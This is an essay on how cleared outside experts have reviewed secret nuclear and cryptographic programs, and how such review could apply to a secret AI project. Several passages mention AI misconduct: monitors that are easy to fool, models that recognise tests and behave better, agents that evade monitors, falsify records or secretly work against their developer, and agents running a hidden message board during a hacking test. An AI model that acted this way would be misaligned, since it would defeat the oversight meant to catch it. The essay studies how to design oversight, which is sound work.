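Since the early Cold War, the American government has let some outside scientists see secret work by giving them clearances and hiring them part-time. The best-known group of these advisers is JASON, which about 20 physicists founded in 1960. A founder's wife took the name, which is not an acronym, from the Greek myth.

### How JASON works

*JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes JASON as a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly leading academics, who all held top secret clearances. JASON's own management chooses new members, who can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. The Pentagon selects most of its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defense industry.

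JASON's members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. JASON and the agency agree on each question beforehand, and it must be specific and technical because JASON does not advise on policy. The agency then gives briefings and supplies background documents, many of them classified, according to *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995). Richard Garwin was a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and took part in JASON's studies.

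The agencies fund JASON through a contract with the research organization MITRE. JASON has no endowment, so its budget is whatever its current studies bring in. In 2004, members earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have made by consulting for industry.

In 2011, between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified. Members thought they were most useful on secret science, which cannot go through ordinary peer review and which small, isolated groups of government scientists may get badly wrong. On JASON's advice, for example, the Pentagon canceled an electrically powered gun for Army tanks. But JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, and most of its reports disappear into classified programs. The publicly known studies are probably more influential than average.

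### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995, American officials preparing for a nuclear test ban treaty disagreed about whether it should allow very small tests. The Energy Department asked JASON whether such tests would help keep existing weapons reliable. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study and recruited four veterans of the nuclear weapons laboratories as co-authors.

They had the records of about 150 tests of modern weapons from the previous 20 years. For each type of weapon, they looked for signs of aging and examined the performance margin, which is the gap between the lowest yield engineers expect from the weapon's first stage and the lowest yield that stage must produce for the weapon to work.

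The main argument for small nuclear tests was that an explosion of about 500 tons could show whether a rebuilt first stage would ignite properly. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, replied that the government would have to keep testing as it rebuilt more weapons, so the test ban treaty would limit the size of tests rather than ban them. They also found no persuasive case for tests below the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, because engineers would have to change a weapon drastically to keep the yield so low. They concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban if it kept inspecting and rebuilding its weapons and could withdraw in an emergency.

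By July 16, the authors had agreed on a four-page unclassified summary. On August 4, before the Energy Department had cleared it for release, a senator read part of it aloud in a debate. Garwin thought the senator had quoted it out of context. The department released the whole summary that day. A week later, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions.

The study gave Clinton technical support for his decision. Weapons designers helped write it, which made it harder to dismiss but also less of an outside review. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, had already criticized an earlier JASON study, objecting that Drell and other members had close ties to the Energy Department. He also complained that the department had not asked JASON which of its projects were essential.

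### The 2006 study of plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and if pits wore out quickly, the government would need a factory to replace them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons, asked JASON to check the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories' estimates of how long pits last.

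JASON received briefings from July 2004 to June 2006. The laboratories' evidence included old nuclear tests with pits of different ages, computer simulations, and experiments on plutonium that scientists had made to age faster by adding a rapidly decaying isotope.

A pit remains acceptable as long as its performance margin is larger than the uncertainty, *U*. In the simplest case, the uncertainty stays the same and the margin shrinks by a known amount, *S*, each year. A new pit with margin *M* will then last (*M* − *U*)/*S* years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uncertainty is 4 and the yearly loss is 0.05. A pit that starts with a margin of 10 will last 120 years. One that starts with 4.5 will last only 10 years, and an error of 0.25 in its margin would change that by five years. JASON therefore wanted further analysis of the weapons with small margins.

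Hemley, Meiron and colleagues concluded in *Pit Lifetime* (2007) that plutonium aging would not prevent most types of first stage from lasting at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. In *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006), Nuclear Watch New Mexico used the finding to argue against a new weapons complex and new warhead designs. Finkbeiner credits one of JASON's stockpile studies, which she does not identify, with helping to end a Bush administration plan for a new warhead.

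### The 2017 report on AI

JASON has also advised the Defense Department on AI. Its report *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was public from the start. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quotes the report's description of a field "jolted" by the unexpected success of neural networks with many layers, the technology behind today's frontier models.

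JASON doubted that engineers could verify deep neural networks the way they verify other software, and thought this might limit the networks' military use. That warning still applies. JASON was less farsighted about AGI, which it considered at most a small part of AI's relevance to the Defense Department. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON also described public fears of an existential threat from AI as uninformed at best. Less than ten years later, people in Washington were proposing a national project to build AGI.

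The report surveyed research for the department but did not examine a particular secret model. It contained little evidence about how an advanced AI agent would behave, because no such agent existed.

### Breaks with sponsors

JASON's independence has twice put its survival at risk. In 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three particular people. JASON refused because they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. JASON almost went out of business, because DARPA provided nearly half of its budget and held the contract through which other agencies paid for studies. The Pentagon office directly above DARPA then gave JASON a new contract.

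JASON was willing to lose its main sponsor rather than let that sponsor choose its members. But it survived only because more senior officials still wanted its advice.

In 2019, the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract, saying this made economic sense. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw the decision as part of a wider trend against independent scientific advice, since the Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee. Members of Congress from both parties called for a permanent solution. Defense Daily reported that NNSA gave JASON a $5 million contract for three studies in June and extended the contract the following January while the Pentagon worked to restore its old arrangement.

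JASON now owed its survival to an agency whose work it reviewed. One of the three studies was about pits, and NNSA wanted to make new pits. In a short letter in November 2019, which NNSA (2020) later sent to Congress, JASON urged the government to resume production "as expeditiously as possible". JASON also complained that the laboratories had not given plutonium aging enough priority, so it was still willing to criticize its sponsor. But its detailed findings were in a classified appendix, so outsiders could not check how well they supported the advice.

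JASON was still working for NNSA in March 2026, when it completed a fuller study of plutonium that Congress had ordered. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports some effects of aging but finds that they "do not call into question present weapons performance." NNSA at first gave campaigners a copy of the unclassified summary with all the findings blacked out. The markings on the censored pages cite an exemption for internal government deliberations, not the one for classified information.

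NNSA released the summary on August 7 but kept the full report secret. Liang (2026) points out in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the findings may weaken NNSA's case for prioritizing large-scale pit production. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* raised the possibility that the agency was suppressing unwelcome science. That remains unproven, and the summary recommends establishing the ability to make pits. But an agency can evidently withhold an outside review for a while even when nothing in it is classified.

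### The Drell panel of 1990

Congress can also appoint its own cleared advisers. In 1990, after newspapers reported safety problems with several nuclear warheads, the House Armed Services Committee asked Drell to lead a panel on weapons safety. The other two members were Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory.

The panel reported in December that new computer simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation in some warheads than designers had estimated. Engineers had already developed ways to reduce the danger, including an electrical system that kept stray signals from firing the weapon and an explosive much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. The electrical system was in only about half the stockpile, and the safer explosive in about a quarter.

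The program's own engineers had been asking for improvements for years. Staff at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's electrical parts, had warned in 1974 that some older bombs and missiles needed modern safety features. Robert Peurifoy, one of the engineers who pressed the case, later joined JASON's 1995 study. The military had reasons to delay, since replacing weapons was expensive and the safer explosive was heavier. The Navy had chosen the ordinary explosive for its newest missile warhead, the W88, partly to save weight, and had placed the warheads around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate.

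In June 1990, while the panel was working, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to remove the SRAM-A, one of the missiles that worried the engineers, from bombers on alert. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert, mainly because the Cold War was ending. But the Navy kept the ordinary explosive in the W88. The panel could publicize the danger and give Congress a trustworthy account of it, but it could not make the military pay for a new warhead.

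### The Skipjack review of 1993

A cleared panel can also assess its subject correctly but miss a flaw in a related part of the system. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key in escrow, so that police with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to the calls.

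The public could not inspect the cipher, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to do so: Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. They published an interim report that July.

The reviewers first considered an attacker who tries every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, while those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, were 56 bits long, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ times as many keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, an attack on Skipjack will take 24 halvings, or 36 years, to become as cheap as an attack on DES was in 1993. The reviewers also found no significant risk that someone would discover a shortcut. They ran some tests but relied partly on the NSA's analysis because they had only a few weeks.

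The reviewers knew that a good cipher could not guarantee a secure system. Their assignment had grown to include other parts of the system, and they promised a final report on them, but they do not seem to have published one. The public therefore had an expert opinion on the cipher but not on the escrow scheme.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow scheme in 1994. He had no access to the secret cipher, but he had a prototype encryption card that used the same scheme. With each encrypted message, the card sent a block of data that police needed to recover the key. The receiving card refused to decrypt the message unless the block passed a 16-bit check.

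A random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the 16-bit check. Blaze's card took about 0.038 seconds to check each attempt, so an attacker would need about 42 minutes on average to find a false block that worked. The attacker could then send a message that the recipient's card would decrypt but the police could not. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze acknowledged that the attack was too slow for many uses, including ordinary telephone calls.

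Blaze's discovery did not break the cipher or contradict the five reviewers. Their confidence in Skipjack was justified. After the government declassified it in 1998, cryptographers found theoretical attacks on versions with up to 31 of its 32 rounds, but no practical attack on the full cipher.

A similar mistake would be easy to make with a secret AI model. Reviewers might correctly report that the model refuses to help build a weapon, even though its monitor is easy to fool. If officials then announced that independent experts had found the system safe, they would be claiming much more than the reviewers had reported.

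### Conditions for a successful review

| Review | Who set the question | Evidence | Public account | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing, 1995 | Energy Department | Test records and weapon designs | Summary within weeks | The president |
| Pit lifetimes, 2006 | NNSA | Two years of laboratory briefings | Shortened report | NNSA and Congress |
| Drell panel, 1990 | House committee | Classified weapons information | Unclassified report | Congress and the Pentagon |
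| Skipjack, 1993 | The administration | The cipher and NSA's analysis of it | Interim report on the cipher | The administration |

None of these groups fully controlled which questions it studied. Reviewers do not need complete freedom to choose their questions, but they should be able to add one when they notice a related danger. JASON has sometimes done this. Talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam alarmed its members in 1967, as POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts. Four of them wrote a study that found no decisive military advantage in using them. The public could not read the study until 2003.

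Reviewers also need a way to check whether their data are complete. JASON depends on briefings from the people it is reviewing, who may unintentionally leave out something important. METR's investigators found a gap in OpenAI's transcripts by taking a random sample of messages, and a secret project could let its reviewers do the same.

JASON can get some of the expertise it needs by recruiting. When it began to study biological weapons in the 1990s, it added biologists and even taught physicists to sequence DNA. For AI, it would need people who have trained and attacked large models, much as it needed the weapons designers in 1995. The rules on financial conflicts might exclude some of the best candidates.

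An unclassified summary lets other scientists look for mistakes and lets voters know that a problem exists. The project should agree to a publication date before the study begins. Otherwise officials can read the findings before deciding whether to publish them, as NNSA did in 2026.

Someone who receives the report must also have the power to change the program. According to Finkbeiner, Congress has sometimes refused to renew funding for a nuclear program until JASON has reviewed the program. That gives managers a strong reason to cooperate with the review, but Congress would have to attach another condition to the money to make them fix what the reviewers find.

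### Whether a summer study is fast enough for AI

Plutonium ages over decades, so a two-year review of it is still useful when it comes out. Congress ordered JASON's latest plutonium study in its fiscal 2024 spending law, JASON finished in March 2026, and the summary became public that August. An AI developer could replace its best model several times in that period. JASON's AI report came out in January 2017, five months before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design most language models now use.

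JASON can work faster. It had the main conclusions of the 1995 study ready by midsummer. But even six weeks may be too long if officials must decide within days whether to deploy a model, and a model that appears in October should not have to wait until July for review.

Summer studies are better suited to questions whose answers remain useful when the model changes. Cleared scientists could examine whether a project's tests can detect deception, or whether its monitoring would catch an agent that falsified records. They could also tell the project which changes to a model should require new tests. Another body would have to test each model, perhaps one of the federally funded centers that Liu proposes or a standing safety board with full-time staff.

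JASON could also keep a small group working on AI throughout the year. JASON reviewed the pit program in stages over two years, and the laboratories changed some of their research in response to its earlier advice. But it already has trouble persuading academics to give up their summers, and some come for only part of the session. Members of a year-round group would probably need better pay and leave from their universities.

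## Peer review and safety boards in secret nuclear programs

JASON's members stop their review when a study ends. American nuclear programs have also had standing reviewers, who can follow the work as it changes and return to unfixed problems. But the best-known safety check on secret nuclear work came before these arrangements, and only people inside the project took part.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

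At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking the chance.

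Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon found reasons to doubt Teller's idea. Teller then gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown such a fire to be "incredibly impossible", according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. Bethe and Teller did further calculations before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

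Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. The report became public only in the 1970s.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the energy that hot air would lose as radiation with the energy it would gain from fusion. If the ratio of losses to gains is above 1, the reaction dies out. The paper deliberately assumes that nitrogen is much more reactive than was believed, and the lowest ratio it finds is still about 1.6. At that point, fusion would have had to release 60% more energy than this exaggerated estimate to keep the reaction going.

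The ratio fell that low only at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. A bomb would also have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters to heat enough air. The ratio left out another form of energy loss, so the real margin was wider. The authors still wanted more research because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

#### Review by insiders alone

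The physicists were right, and their method was sound. Several capable people worked on the problem, and they chose assumptions that made a disaster look more likely. Outside reviewers would also have been hard to find, since the project employed many of the best nuclear physicists in the Allied countries.

During the Manhattan Project, everyone who checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was helping to build the bomb, and nobody outside the project decided how small the risk had to be. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton had been willing to accept odds of about three in a million. Hans Bethe later rejected that account, and the Los Alamos report LA-602 contains a ratio rather than a probability. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood confirmed the report's conclusion in an open physics journal, but they worked at Livermore, which also designs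 nuclear weapons.

In 1954, insiders at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it produced a large amount of extra fuel. Fallout from the test sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Unlike the review in the 1940s, the Bravo calculation did not have a wide enough margin for an error of that size.

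### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

Livermore opened in 1952 and gave Los Alamos a rival. Each laboratory is responsible for particular warheads, but the other has cleared staff who know how to design warheads. They can review the designs without anyone outside the nuclear program seeing them.

Every year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must assess whether US nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the government needs a nuclear test to be sure. The practice began in the 1990s, and Congress later made it law. Each director must use a red team, with members from the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore also have separate teams that assess each other's warheads using their own computer programs.

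Suppose inspectors at Livermore find a crack in a warhead component, and the designers conclude from a simulation that it is harmless. A Los Alamos team can take the drawings, the inspection results and the records of old nuclear tests, and run its own simulation. If the two results disagree, at least one is wrong, but they could both still be wrong if they agree, because both laboratories adjusted their simulation programs to match many of the same old tests.

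The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says a nuclear test is in some sense "the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. Without tests, the laboratories have to rely much more on one another's judgment.

Peer review was most systematic in the annual assessment and in programs to extend the life of warheads. For most other work, the National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or how to act on the findings. A manager could therefore skip an awkward review or choose friendly reviewers without breaking any rule. Sandia, which has no rival laboratory, did have useful guidance.

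The committee was also worried about the reviewers' skills. Tabirian (2016) reported in *Committee* that the committee found too little competition between the laboratories to maintain the ability to design and produce weapons. A reviewer who has only maintained other people's designs may be less likely to notice a bad one.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

During the Cold War, the U.S. government shielded its weapons plants from independent oversight to maximize production. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In 1988, after revelations about reckless operations at the plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

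The president appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Senate's consent. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the Board's *DNFSB Board*. The Board has its own technical staff with security clearances. It reviews the Energy Department's defense plants and laboratories but does not oversee weapon design.

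By law, the Secretary of Energy must give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may deny access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for the job. In most secret programs, the officials under review decide what access a review requires.

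The Board sends formal recommendations to the Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. Weapons Complex Monitor points out that the department does not have to follow the Board's advice. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Board asked for yearly reports on safety improvements there instead.

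#### What the Board has found

Plant employees can take safety concerns directly to the Board. Workers raised doubts about the quality checks on components used at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The Board investigated and in October 2025 sent the department 19 possible safety improvements. The department missed an April 2026 deadline to respond.

The Board can also tell the public about hazards at secret sites. American scientists do experiments with plutonium and high explosives about 1,000 feet underground in Nevada, without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. People have known since at least 1989 that geological faults run through the tunnels, but nobody has established whether the faults are active. Equipment could fall on an experiment during an earthquake and set off the explosives, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel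 flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*. The Board wrote to the Secretary about this risk in 2024. In 2026, its staff told a meeting of seismologists that the department had still taken no substantive action.

On October 28, 2026, plutonium residue caught fire inside a safety box at Savannah River, where workers had been handling far more of the material than before. The extinguisher failed to put out the fire, which burned for 45 minutes, and some first responders had trouble getting through security because their badges lacked the right designations. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* takes these details from the Board's one-page public report. The rules that protected the site's secrets also hindered the emergency response.

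#### Order 140.1 and the response of Congress

In 2018, the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which let the department rather than the Board decide what access was appropriate and allowed officials to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 by narrowing the Secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirming that the Board could see deliberative documents but not publish them. The department rewrote its order, and in 2022 it signed an agreement with the Board on how they would work together.

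The same act made it harder to keep the Board staffed. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, in most cases it stopped members from serving after their terms ended. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the Board had not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic. A retirement in early 2025 left it with two, one short of a quorum. Members could stay on to preserve a quorum, but the Board had already lost its quorum when Thomas Summers's term expired that October, so he could not stay.

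*DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Summers's departure left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Board loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. It can still inspect, write letters and publish findings, but the Secretary of Energy has no duty to publicly accept or reject them. As of November 2026, the White House had not nominated enough people to fill the Board.

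#### Access denials in 2026

In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months. A year later, the board (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history."

Some of the refusals followed a memo of March 10, 2026, in which two senior Energy Department officials told field managers to withhold drafts and deliberative information. If managers thought a request might exceed the Board's authority, they were to send it to headquarters before providing anything. NNSA then withdrew the Board's access to weekly reports from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where Feynman had found the uranium boxes. Electrical testers are used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, and a faulty one could send stray current into a weapon. NNSA also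 stopped supporting a review of these testers while it considered whether the Board had authority over them.

In Nevada, the department has refused to give the Board unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases, according to Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, says the Board's staff consider the new denials worse than those of 2018.

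The March memo emphasized that the Board only gives advice, that the department remains responsible for its plants, and that the president and Secretary need to protect their deliberations. The department's concern is reasonable, since officials may discuss an unfinished safety rule less frankly if a critic is listening. But Congress has already considered it and decided that the Board may read deliberative documents if it keeps them confidential. In a letter of April 29, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) argued that the memo repeated positions Congress had rejected. The department had not answered by July 10.

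The department justified the eight denials by saying that the documents were internal or unfinished, or concerned matters outside the Board's remit. It did not base any denial on the reviewers' clearances. A clearance and a statutory right of access were not enough to obtain the documents, because the Board's main recourse after a refusal was to complain to Congress.

### Outside review of naval reactors

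The 1988 law does not let the Board inspect the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which designs reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers. Much of the design information is classified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, has no authority to license naval reactors either.

The Navy nevertheless submits new reactor designs to the Commission's staff and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of mostly part-time outside experts. Teller chaired a predecessor of this committee in the late 1940s. Cleared reviewers examine the classified design in closed sessions and advise the Navy. They are used to questioning reactor builders and are not responsible for delivering a submarine on time.

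The Navy can reject the outside reviewers' advice, but it has a practical reason to take it seriously. Its ships need to enter crowded ports at home and abroad, and a reactor accident could close those ports to the whole nuclear fleet. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Its strict training and engineering standards probably explain more of this record than the outside reviews do, but the public cannot read enough of the reviews to check this.

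Neither the Navy's reviewers nor any of the others can stop work on their own authority.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Power to stop work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | None; everyone worked on the bomb | Full | None; project leaders decided | Report secret until the 1970s |
| Laboratory peer review | Rival laboratories under the same agency | Designs, inspections and test records | None; directors can report that a weapon is unsafe | Mostly classified |
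| Safety Board | Separate agency in the executive branch | Broad legal right, which the department resisted in 2018 and 2026 | None; the Secretary must answer formal recommendations | Public letters and reports, without protected details |
| Naval reactor review | Civilian regulator and part-time experts | Classified designs, with the Navy's cooperation | None; the Navy needs no license | Little technical detail |

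### Applying these arrangements to AI

Two physicists could disagree about how easily nitrogen fuses and still agree that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere if the ratio of energy lost to energy produced by fusion stayed above 1. Inspectors at a uranium plant can likewise calculate how close a container is to a chain reaction and compare the result with a fixed limit. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of misalignment to compare with such a limit.

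Reviewers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. If it misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate in such trials is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trials, that limit is about 0.3%, which could still mean up to 30 failures a day in a system that performs 10,000 tasks daily. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not recognize them as tests and behave better, which is not a concern with plutonium.

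LA-602 dealt with uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions. AI evaluators can do this for some questions. UK AISI switches off a model's filters to see how well it can hack, and OpenAI instructed models to evade their monitors to see whether they could. A second team could repeat either test and compare the results. But a monitor that catches every attempt does not prove that the model has no tendency to deceive.

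A state AI project could also copy the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore by giving a second team the model weights, training records and enough computing power to do its own tests. AI would be easier to review than warheads in one respect, because the teams could run the real model thousands of times. Both teams might still miss the same problems, and keeping two expert teams would be expensive.

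Much of a safety board's work does not depend on settled physics. Anyone could understand the failed extinguisher and the badge problem at Savannah River. A safety board for an AI project could check whether the monitors were running, whether anyone had altered the logs, and whether staff had followed up on alerts. At OpenAI, a board inspector could have asked why the hacking test continued after staff found the agents' message board.

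## Ways to test a secret model without exposing it

A safety board with the right to read everything will learn many of a project's secrets, and managers will worry about what its inspectors take away with them. Other arrangements limit what reviewers can see or take away. A developer can let them work on site under agreed rules, or a government can supervise a secure room where they work. Reviewers and developers can also use special hardware or mathematics to run a test without showing each other everything they contribute.

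### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI developer and has standing access to its systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that such an evaluator could watch a model in training and talk to the people building it.

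On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of each company's board receives the reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see.

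#### METR's work inside Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. These terms are much better than METR's terms with OpenAI in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed.

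On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. A secret government project would probably remove at least as much evidence from a published review.

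Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though that sum probably covers much more than evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, since a firm with other contracts has more to lose from a harsh report.

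#### OpenAI's pilot assessments

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The terms below come from the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Only that run in the first phase |
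| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but objects that they get short projects, no access to OpenAI's internal messages and a limited choice of staff to talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI says that the pilots meet its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, because the accord asks for less than Altman promised.

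Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Interviews are only useful if staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Staff on a classified project could fear prosecution as well as dismissal. They would need written permission to answer an evaluator's questions.

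### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

A government can also insist that a supplier open its product to reviewers in a secure building. Britain did this with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment to British telephone networks. In 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearances examined the company's source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre, oversaw their technical work.

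In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and it included people from government, the telephone companies and Huawei. Each year, accountants checked whether the centre was sufficiently independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, so a programmer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others. The National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain would be able to manage the national security risks in the long term.

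The engineers also could not generally confirm that the equipment in British networks ran the code they had read. Reviewers can check this by repeating the build, which turns source code into machine code, and comparing the results, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to do this reliably.

AI reviewers could check the weights more easily. They could compare a hash of the model they tested with a hash of the model in use. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. They would also have to check the instructions, filters and tools around the model.

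The Banbury centre found flaws, and the board reported them publicly without publishing Huawei's code. Neither could stop a telephone company from buying the equipment. In July 2020, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It did so mainly because new American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips.

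Huawei cooperated because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A government AI laboratory would have no such incentive, so a legislature would probably have to make the laboratory's funding conditional on giving outside reviewers access.

### Secure enclaves

The engineers in Banbury had to see Huawei's secrets to do their work, but a secure enclave could let reviewers test a model without seeing its weights. An enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents, and it can prove which program ran. It could also hide the reviewers' questions from the developer, who might otherwise use them in training.

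Suppose a British institute has 500 secret prompts and an American project has a secret model. They could follow a protocol that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe:

1. The two sides agree on a result and on who will receive it. The result might be the number of prompts that led the model to give dangerous advice.
2. One side starts the enclave. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key that even the computer's owner cannot read.
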